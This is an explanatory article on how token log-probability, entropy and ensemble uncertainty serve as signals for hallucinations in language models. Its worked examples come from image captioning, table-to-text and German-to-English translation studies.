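# Token log-probability and entropy as signals of confidently wrong language model output

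## What a language model's probabilities are and how they become a warning signal

A language model is a computer system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Chat assistants and translation systems write by repeating this step. Token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens. Researchers use low log-probability or high entropy as a warning that the text may be a hallucination, meaning that it is false or that the document it summarises does not support it. These signals require little extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. Their main weakness is that a model can assign high probability to every token of a false statement.

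### From the next token to a whole text

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can write.

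At each position, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The system picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the context and repeats the process. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

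The probability of a longer stretch is the product of these steps. For an output of tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ written in response to an input $x$,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_{<i})$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. In the toy example "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each factor takes the earlier tokens as given, whether or not they were right. Once a model has written that the inventor of the telephone was "Thomas", the token "Edison" is very probable, and its high probability is poor evidence that the sentence is true.

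These probabilities also depend on the "temperature", a number by which developers often divide the logits before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, though the network's logits are the same. Anyone comparing scores from two systems has to know whether the probabilities were computed with or without this division.

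### Log-probability, perplexity and the weakest token

The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote:

$$\ell_i=\log P(w_i \mid x, w_{<i})$$

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, one with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has −3.00. Logarithms are useful because multiplying many probabilities below 1 soon gives a number too small for a computer to store. Jurafsky and Martin explain that adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

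An answer has many tokens, and a detector usually wants one number. The simplest is the sum, $\sum_i \ell_i$, which is the log-probability of the whole output. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, also called Seq-Logprob:

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i$$

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$, so it ranks answers identically. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the term loosely, describing perplexity as the negative log-likelihood divided by length without mentioning the exponential. The minimum token probability, $\min_i P(w_i \mid x, w_{<i})$, depends only on the least likely token.

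Two invented four-token answers show how much these summaries can differ. Answer A has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.95. Answer B has a probability of 0.45 for each token.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.38 | −3.19 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.84 | −0.80 |
| Perplexity | 2.33 | 2.22 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Answers A and B are nearly the same on the first three rows. But the model gave A's third token a probability of one in twenty and the tokens around it high probabilities, while it gave middling probabilities to all the tokens in B. If A's third token is a date or a surname, a reader would want a warning there, but the mean doesn't show that token's low probability.

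### Why take an average, then?

The sum of an answer's token log-probabilities falls as the answer gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.66, while forty such tokens have a joint probability of 0.015. If answers were ranked by this sum, long ones would look suspicious simply because of their length.

Averaging dilutes the effect of an improbable token, and the dilution grows with length. In an answer of forty tokens, with one at probability 0.05 and the rest at 0.95, the mean log-probability is −0.12, about the same as for forty tokens at 0.88. Dividing by length also doesn't fully remove the influence of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fitted straight lines to the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on German-to-English translation. Uncertainty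 measured by the sum of log-probabilities rose steeply with length (a slope of 0.445 on normalised scales), while uncertainty measured by perplexity and by mean token entropy fell slightly (−0.076 and −0.113). Translation quality hardly changed with length, so all three trends were mostly artefacts. The paper corrects for them by fitting such a line and keeping only each answer's distance from it.

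The sum's bias against long answers is useful in mathematics. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, scored answers from eight models to three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the summed log-probability separated wrong answers from right ones better than the mean did in all 24 comparisons. A likely reason is that hard problems need long solutions, and long solutions go wrong more often. Vashurin and colleagues did find that accuracy fell with length on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If so, the sum partly measures difficulty through length, which helps on a mathematics test but not when comparing two translations of the same sentence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also cites a theoretical result by Aichberger and colleagues that justifies using the negative log-probability of the most likely sequence,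 without dividing by length, as a measure of uncertainty.

The minimum avoids dilution, but a long text is more likely to contain an odd but harmless token that lowers the score. It did worse than the mean for some of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's models and better for others. How much text is searched for the least confident token seems to matter. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, scored single claims instead of whole answers, and in their preliminary experiments the highest token entropy within a claim clearly outperformed the average.

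### Token entropy

Log-probability concerns the token that the model wrote. Token entropy concerns the whole distribution from which that token came:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, w_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x, w_{<i})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, and entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is about 0.17 nats. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give another example in which a model completes "The Bank of Canada is expected to" with "raise" at probability 0.6, "cut" at 0.3 and "hold" at 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats. The usual summary for a whole answer is the mean entropy over its token positions.

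Entropy and log-probability can give conflicting signals about the same token. Suppose the system samples from the 0.97/0.01/0.01/0.01 distribution and draws one of the rare tokens. The log-probability is −4.61, a strong warning, but the entropy is still 0.17 because it does not depend on which token is drawn. This conflict cannot arise under greedy decoding, which always takes the top token.

Calculating entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services typically return only the top 20 or so. This restriction made little difference when Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed their scores for one small model with the full vocabulary: their measure of detection quality typically changed by about 0.002. A more serious limitation is that one model's entropy does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which shows as disagreement among several models, from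 aleatoric uncertainty, which each model has on its own.

### Expected wording and true statements

A model's output can be wrong because it lacks faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model received (such as a document, a table or an image), or factuality, which is agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. A model that names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone makes a factual error. A model that receives a passage placing the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and summarises the location as "the mountain ranges of central Africa", is unfaithful to the passage. The survey also counts ignored instructions and self-contradiction as failures of faithfulness, which is a wider use of the term than the one here. A summary can be faithful but false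 if it repeats a mistake in its source, or unfaithful but true if it adds a correct detail from elsewhere.

A token probability directly measures only how expected the wording is, given the text so far. This is because pretraining adjusts the network to minimise the average negative log-probability of the next token in an enormous body of text, the same quantity that a detector later uses as a sign of doubt. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this procedure enforces truth. Expectedness is still some evidence of truth, because in the training text the name Charles Darwin usually follows a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and no single wrong name comes up nearly as often. The evidence is weaker where the text repeats a popular mistake or says almost nothing on the subject.

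Harmless choices of wording also affect the score. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give equal probability to opening with "Canberra" and opening with "The". The entropy is then 0.69 nats, even if the model would name Canberra either way. A measure called semantic entropy is designed to avoid this problem by grouping several sampled answers by meaning. The kind of token also matters. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model it tested, so an answer full of numerals can score as more certain than a prose answer for that reason alone.

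*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that nobody should base probabilities about the world on token log-probabilities, because a language model is by definition a distribution over strings, and what its probabilities can mean depends on how it is trained and decoded. This seems right as an objection to reading 0.9 as "90% likely to be true". But a token's probability can still serve as a warning signal if it is lower, on the whole, for wrong answers than for right ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

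### Turning a score into a detector

A score becomes a detector when someone picks a threshold and flags every answer on the wrong side of it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the detector flags 25, of which 15 are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A stricter threshold flags more answers, which can raise recall and never lowers it, but usually lowers precision.

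To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random ranking gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report an AUROC of 0.33 for the mean log-probability on GSM8K, meaning that wrong answers tended to have a higher mean than right ones. The sum of the same tokens' log-probabilities reached 0.79.

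AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are, which matters to anyone using the detector. The detector above catches 75% of wrong answers and falsely flags one right answer in eight. If only 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it catches 15 of them but also raises about 122 false alarms, so its precision is 11%, down from 60% when 20% of answers were wrong. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does reflect how rare errors are. Its chance level equals the share of wrong answers, 0.02 in this case and 0.20 in the earlier one, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share.

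Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if answers given 90% are right nine times in ten. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in bin $B_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. A bin with average confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.75 contributes a gap of 0.17, weighted by its size. Good calibration does not make a good detector. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.5. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro saw something close to this in practice: their estimates of a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark could be good even where the same scores barely separated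 its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The confident error

Once there is a threshold, every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The score looks certain** | Passes, as it should | Confident error: passes unnoticed |
| **The score looks uncertain** | False alarm, which lowers precision | Caught, which raises recall |

Pesaranghader and Li observe that entropy fails completely in the top right cell, because the distribution has a sharp peak on the wrong token and looks just like the distribution behind a well-known fact. They propose calibration error as the remedy, but it can't identify which individual answers are wrong. It describes a group of answers that someone has already checked. It can show that a model is wrong a quarter of the time when its confidence is 0.92, but not which answers are wrong. Moving the threshold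 helps only with borderline cases. If a model gives 0.99 to a false date and to each of a hundred true ones, any threshold that flags the false date also flags the true ones.

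## Token entropy and deep ensembles in image captions and table descriptions

A probability score is more useful when more of a model's errors come with measurable uncertainty. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, were the first to study this across more than one kind of writing task. They tested models that caption photographs and a model that describes tables. These systems are small and old by 2026 standards, so their error rates are of little use for judging current ones. But researchers still use the same measures of uncertainty, and later experiments have found many of the same limits.

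### Two sources of entropy

Take one position in a caption, and let $c_i$ stand for the image and the words already written. Some tokens in the vocabulary $V$ would make the caption false at that point. If $V_h$ is the set of those tokens, and the system samples its next token, the probability of a hallucination is

$$P(w_i \in V_h \mid c_i)=\sum_{v \in V_h} P(v \mid c_i)$$

Token entropy at the same position splits along the same line:

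$$H_i=-\sum_{v \notin V_h} P(v \mid c_i)\log P(v \mid c_i)\;-\sum_{v \in V_h} P(v \mid c_i)\log P(v \mid c_i)$$

The left-hand sum comes from uncertainty among suitable words, and the right-hand sum comes from the probability the model gives to unsuitable ones. If a photograph shows a sofa, a model that gives 0.5 each to "sofa" and "couch" has an entropy of 0.69 nats and no chance of hallucinating. Replacing "couch" with "bench" leaves the entropy unchanged, but the model then hallucinates half the time.

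Xiao and Wang acknowledge that this does not imply a monotonic relationship, so higher entropy need not mean a higher risk. They note that the risk of hallucination can be near zero only if the right-hand sum is near zero. But a near-zero sum does not guarantee a low risk, because $-p \log p$ is small when $p$ is close to 1 as well as when it is close to 0. If the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.99, the right-hand sum is only 0.01 nats, and the caption is wrong 99 times in 100.

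### Splitting the entropy with several models

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a way to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction. They trained the same network several times, each time with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommend five copies by default, each trained on the full dataset because training on random resamples made the results worse. Monte Carlo dropout, an alternative that takes less computation, gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it.

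Let $P_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ at one position, and let $\bar P$ be the average over all $M$ members. The entropy of the average, $H(\bar P)$, is the total uncertainty. The mean of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is what remains:

$$u_{\mathrm{ep}}=H(\bar P)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(P_m)$$

To see why this difference measures disagreement, write the total entropy as an average over members:

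$$H(\bar P)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v \in V}P_m(v)\log \bar P(v)$$

Subtracting the mean member entropy then gives

$$u_{\mathrm{ep}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v \in V}P_m(v)\log\frac{P_m(v)}{\bar P(v)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, here each member's from the average. It is never negative, and the whole expression is zero only when all members make the same prediction. The whole expression cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 nats for five members.

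Xiao and Wang illustrate the split with three members and a vocabulary of three tokens. In one case, every member gives each token a probability of one third. In the other, each member gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two. The average prediction is uniform in both cases, so the total entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats. In the second case, though, each member's entropy is only 0.11 nats, which leaves 0.99 for disagreement. The last row of the table adds a case that they do not discuss.

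| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each 98% sure of a different token | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| All 98% sure of the same token | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The numbers in the last row are the same whether the shared token is right or wrong.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept this arithmetic but doubt that the two parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a yes-or-no question, for example, one learner might have no information about the probability of "yes" and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, while another has narrowed it down to exactly 0 or exactly 1. The total is 0.69 nats for both, but the epistemic part is 0.19 for the first learner and 0.69 for the second, which has more information. Wimmer and colleagues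 also argue that nobody can estimate the aleatoric part cleanly, because the estimate comes from ensemble members that have incomplete information themselves. Ensembles usually have only five to ten members, which sample the possible predictions very coarsely.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) and other recent work avoid some of these problems by splitting variance instead of entropy. For each label, that paper takes the variance of the members' probabilities as the epistemic part. In the example where each member prefers a different token, that part is 0.209 of a total of 0.222, so the two methods agree there. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of the entropy split but keeps it because it is widespread and has worked in practice, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*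 (2026) still describes it as standard. For detecting hallucinations, what the parts are called matters less than whether their values predict errors. However, if one member is sure of "sofa" and another of "couch", the epistemic part is high even though they agree about the picture.

### Entropy and errors in captions

Xiao and Wang trained four captioning models on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions and object labels. Three used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Of these, FC starts from a summary of the whole image, Att2In can focus on parts of it, and BUTD focuses on objects and other prominent regions. The fourth was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

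Xiao and Wang identified hallucinated objects with the method from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to 80 kinds of object. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears in neither the image's labels nor its human captions. For all four models, the share of object words that were hallucinated rose with token entropy.

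They then checked the verbs in 400 captions from each model by hand, counting a verb as hallucinated if it did not suit the picture. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated verbs in each entropy band.

| Token entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.27 | 3.39 | 1.92 | 6.58 |
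| 2.4–3.2 | 12.86 | 6.58 | 12.77 | 8.82 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.71 | 12.07 | 17.24 | 12.00 |
| Over 4.0 | 31.03 | 22.03 | 25.53 | 43.75 |

The trend is clear but crude as a warning. Most verbs were right even in the top band, so a detector that flagged all of them would raise more false alarms than true ones. It would also miss the errors the Transformer made in its lowest band. The 43.75% error rate in the top band may come from very few verbs, since it is exactly seven in sixteen and the 400 captions were split across six bands.

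Some hand-picked captions from BUTD suggest that entropy is higher when a picture is hard to interpret, though the model's word is sometimes still correct. The word "motorcycle" had an entropy of 0.58 for an ordinary motorcycle in a car park and 4.80 for one covered in vines, and it was correct both times. "Cake" had an entropy of 0.09 at a wedding and 5.29 in a picture where candles in the background looked like cakes.

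The ensemble split helped somewhat. This table shows each part's Pearson correlation with whether a word was hallucinated, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Att2In | 0.268 | 0.360 |
| BUTD | 0.228 | 0.334 |
| FC | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| Transformer | 0.131 | 0.269 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than aleatoric uncertainty for every model, although only barely for FC. All the correlations are weak, partly because hallucinations are rare, which tends to lower this kind of correlation even for a useful score. For the Transformer, a linear relationship with epistemic uncertainty accounts for about 7% (0.269 squared) of the variation in whether a word was hallucinated. For aleatoric uncertainty, the figure is under 2%. AUROC would have been more informative, but Xiao and Wang did not report it.

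Later work on larger models finds the same difference in averages. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) measured entropy in captions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text. The mean was 3.265 for 589 hallucinated nouns and 1.948 for 2,949 correct ones. But the preceding article made nearly as large a difference, with nouns after "a" averaging 3.190 and nouns after "the" averaging 2.001. Among the nouns after "a" that the researchers could label, 853 were correct and 248 hallucinated. An entropy threshold would probably flag many correct nouns just because they follow "a", which leaves more possibilities open.

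*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) tested a detector that used only token uncertainty, and it classified 50.57% of object mentions correctly, about as good as chance. The test was a hard one, because it used LLaVA-1.5 on images chosen to provoke hallucinations. Another method, which hid parts of the image and checked whether the object disappeared from the caption, reached 78.77%.

Uncertainty adds little even when a detector combines it with other evidence. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to spot hallucinated objects from three kinds of information: the model's attention to the image, its confidence (including token entropy), and simple facts about the caption, such as a word's position and whether it is repeated. The full detector had an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5, and replacing the confidence measures with noise lowered this only to 0.929.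 Without attention, adding confidence to the caption facts raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.828. The caption facts do so well because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption and appear only once. Rohrbach and colleagues had already found in 2018 that hallucinated objects came on average sixth in sentences of nine words.

### Sentences written from tables

The table experiment used ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables, each with certain cells highlighted and a sentence describing them. Xiao and Wang trained a recurrent model on 120,761 examples, had it describe 7,700 others, ranked its sentences by mean token entropy, and compared the lowest, middle and highest 5%. People judged whether each sentence was fluent and whether the table supported it, and BLEU measured its overlap with a human-written reference.

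| Group | Mean entropy | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04–0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 |
| Medium | 0.83–0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| High | 1.83–3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |

These differences are much more striking than the caption correlations, partly because the comparison leaves out 85% of the sentences and keeps both extremes. Fluency also fell sharply along with faithfulness. More than half of the high-entropy sentences were not fluent, and a reader would have distrusted many of them without any score. Warnings are more useful for sentences that read well but are false. In the medium group, where entropy was ordinary, 87.3% of sentences were fluent but only 78.9% were faithful, so at least 8.4% were both fluent and unfaithful.

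However, only 7.7% of low-entropy sentences covered more of the table than the human reference did, compared with 16.9% of medium-entropy sentences. Xiao and Wang suggest that the model's entropy is higher when it includes facts that human writers sometimes leave out. If so, choosing the lowest-entropy sentences favours the safest facts over the most complete description.

### Penalising uncertainty while writing

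If uncertain words are more often wrong, a system could try to avoid them. Xiao and Wang built this idea into beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts at once. At each step, ordinary beam search extends every partial text with every possible token, then keeps the $B$ results with the highest total log-probability. Their "uncertainty-aware" version instead ranks each candidate $y$ by

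$$\log P(y \mid x)-\lambda\,u(y \mid x)$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty accumulated over the candidate's tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0$ the search is the ordinary one. They tried aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty as $u$, using five-member ensembles. The epistemic values were on a smaller scale, so these needed weights of 10 to 80, compared with 0.1 to 4 for the others.

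The penalty can only make the search prefer partial captions that avoid uncertain positions. After "sitting on top of a", it cannot favour "shelf" over "table", because the uncertainty at a position, like token entropy, is the same whichever token comes next. One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. Ordinary search produced "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table", where the table was a hallucination. With an epistemic weight of 20, the caption became "a vase filled with lots of white flowers", which drops the whole phrase and adds a correct colour.

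The method had both gains and losses for BUTD across the test set. Generic captions are stock sentences that could go with any picture.

| Penalty | Weight $\lambda$ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
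| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

In counts calculated from the percentages, the strongest epistemic penalty reduced hallucinated mentions from about 403 to 234 and correct mentions from about 6,925 to 6,259. The captions lost roughly four correct mentions for every hallucination removed, compared with about twelve at the strongest aleatoric penalty. Some loss may be acceptable, since the human captions mentioned only 6,114 objects. But CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, also fell as the penalty weight rose, though it fell less for a given reduction in hallucinations when the penalty was epistemic.

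The aleatoric penalty made more than a quarter of BUTD's captions generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". A model can produce a memorised sentence like this with low entropy whatever the photograph shows. Xiao and Wang suggest that penalising aleatoric uncertainty pushes the model towards low-entropy predictions everywhere, even where several words would be acceptable. An epistemic penalty does not affect such positions as long as the ensemble members agree on the probability distribution over words.

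The gain on tables is doubtful. An epistemic weight of 10 raised faithfulness from 79% to 84%, but lowered fluency from 92% to 83% and BLEU from 40.1 to 33.6. At a weight of 20, faithfulness fell back to 80% and fluency to 73%. Each percentage comes from 100 sentences, so the five-point rise in faithfulness is smaller than its standard error of about 5.5 points and could easily be chance. The nineteen-point fall in fluency at a weight of 20 is unlikely to be chance. The penalty removed some real errors. Ordinary search wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award for a performance "in janet gaynor", and the penalised version stopped after naming the award. But the penalty also removed correct facts, including the Olympic Games at which a sailor had scored his points.

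Zohrabi and colleagues later got much better results from beam search by using their trained detector to choose among candidate captions from LLaVA-1.5. The share of hallucinated object mentions fell from 15.6% to 7.2%. The captions' F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the mentions with coverage of the objects in the image, rose slightly, from 74.6 to 76.1. The model and test images differ from Xiao and Wang's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that guiding beam search was a reasonable idea and that raw uncertainty was a weak guide.

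### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only reveal an error if its members disagree about it. Rohrbach and colleagues gave two captioning models of different designs a photograph of a pile of luggage, and both wrote that it was on a table, though there was no table. All but one of the models they tested hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, frequently after the words "sitting" or "top". The models that hallucinated most also tended to make the errors that a model trained only on caption text would make. They relied on learned associations between words when they should have used the picture.

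*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) describes the same risk in current vision-language models. A model shown a picture of a blue orange and asked its colour may confidently answer "orange". The paper's method gives more weight to the uncertainty of tokens whose probabilities change when the image is removed. This often, but not always, improved on the plain token scores.

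A deep ensemble has little protection against such habits. Its members have the same design and learn from the same captions, so they are even less likely to disagree than the two models that hallucinated the table. If all five learn that luggage sits on tables, the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero and so is the penalty in the beam search. Large language models from different developers also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate, but they did not count the hallucinations on which all five members agreed, which would show the most that disagreement could catch.

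## Length-normalised log-probability in machine translation

A source sentence constrains its translation more than a photograph constrains its caption, so a bilingual reader can easily spot a translation that is unrelated to its source. Such hallucinations are rare, and researchers used to provoke them, for example by adding noise to the training data. It was unclear whether detectors that caught provoked hallucinations would also catch natural ones. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for hallucinations that an ordinary system produced on clean text. They detected more of them with Seq-Logprob, the translation's mean token log-probability, than with detectors designed for the purpose.

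### What counted as a hallucination

The researchers trained a Transformer with about 77 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to translate German into English. They used two thirds of a public collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs for training. They then removed noisy pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million, and had the model translate the German side of each.

A translation counted as a hallucination only if its content was detached from the source, which could happen in three ways.

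| Type | Meaning of the German | The model's translation | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm …" | 90 |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |

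Oscillatory translations repeat words or phrases. Strongly detached ones keep some link to the source (here, Stockholm), and fully detached ones keep none. The last two examples read well, so someone who knew no German would have no reason to doubt them.

Guerreiro and colleagues did not count omissions or mistranslated names and dates as hallucinations. They reasoned that a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate something in the source, although they acknowledge that such errors are critical in a working system. Their results therefore concern gross failures and provide little evidence about translations that get one surname wrong.

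Two professional translators labelled 3,415 translations. They judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to contain lesser errors and 294 to be hallucinations. On a shared sample of 400, they agreed closely about oscillation and full detachment, with kappa scores of 0.86 and 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less about strong detachment, with a score of 0.45.

### Flagging the least confident translations

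Guerreiro and colleagues turned Seq-Logprob into a detector by setting a cut-off that flagged the lowest-scoring 0.4% of translations, about 5,000. They chose 0.4% because earlier work had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, and they expected a low rate on clean data. About 10,000 sentences were enough to find nearly the same cut-off.

A threshold of this kind flags a fixed share of translations, regardless of how many are hallucinations. If only one translation in a thousand were a hallucination, at least three quarters of the flags would be false alarms, however well the score detected hallucinations.

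The competing detectors with continuous scores got the same quota. Two of them used attention, the weights a Transformer gives each source word as it writes. One flagged translations for which the model had put almost all its attention on the marker at the end of the source sentence. Nearly all of these translations were correct, although many researchers believed that hallucinating models show this pattern. The other measured the share of source words that received very little attention, and it came second to Seq-Logprob. Seq-Logprob had also flagged the great majority of the hallucinations this detector caught, so there was little reason to use both.

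A simple count of repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations.

The failure of COMET-QE was more surprising. This neural network, trained to predict human quality ratings from the source and the translation, was then the leading method of its type. Most of the translations it flagged were bad, but few were hallucinations, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. The likely reason is that its training data contained few terrible translations, so it never learned to rank them below merely poor ones. It did well on oscillatory hallucinations, however.

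The related model COMET also takes a human reference translation as input, which would not be available in everyday use. COMET detected the most hallucinations overall, but Seq-Logprob performed about as well without a reference.

The paper's explanation is that the model is not confident when it hallucinates. One plausible mechanism is that nothing in the German sentence supports "The staff" over many other openings, so the model gives the first words low probabilities. The later words may have probabilities close to 1, since "and helpful" naturally follows "very friendly". In a short sentence, the opening would still lower the mean log-probability.

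### How good is the score?

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues re-tested these detectors on the same 3,415 translations and added others, including LaBSE and ALTI. LaBSE converts the source and the translation into vectors and measures their similarity. ALTI estimates how much each token of the translation depends on the source rather than on the words already written. The table gives each detector's AUROC and its precision at the threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations.

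| Detector | AUROC, all types | Precision, all types | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| COMET (sees the reference) | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| ALTI | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

Seq-Logprob had an AUROC of 0.830, but its precision at this threshold was 13.9%, or about six false alarms for every hallucination caught. Nearly one translation in ten was a hallucination, so flagging every translation would have been only a little less precise. COMET-QE, which had looked much worse, matched Seq-Logprob there.

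The score is best at finding the most extreme failures. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for fully detached hallucinations, 0.802 for strongly detached ones and 0.711 for oscillatory ones. In plots by Dale and colleagues, the scores of lesser errors were distributed much like those of correct translations. So even in this favourable case, low log-probability was a sign of detachment from the source but only a weak sign of error in general.

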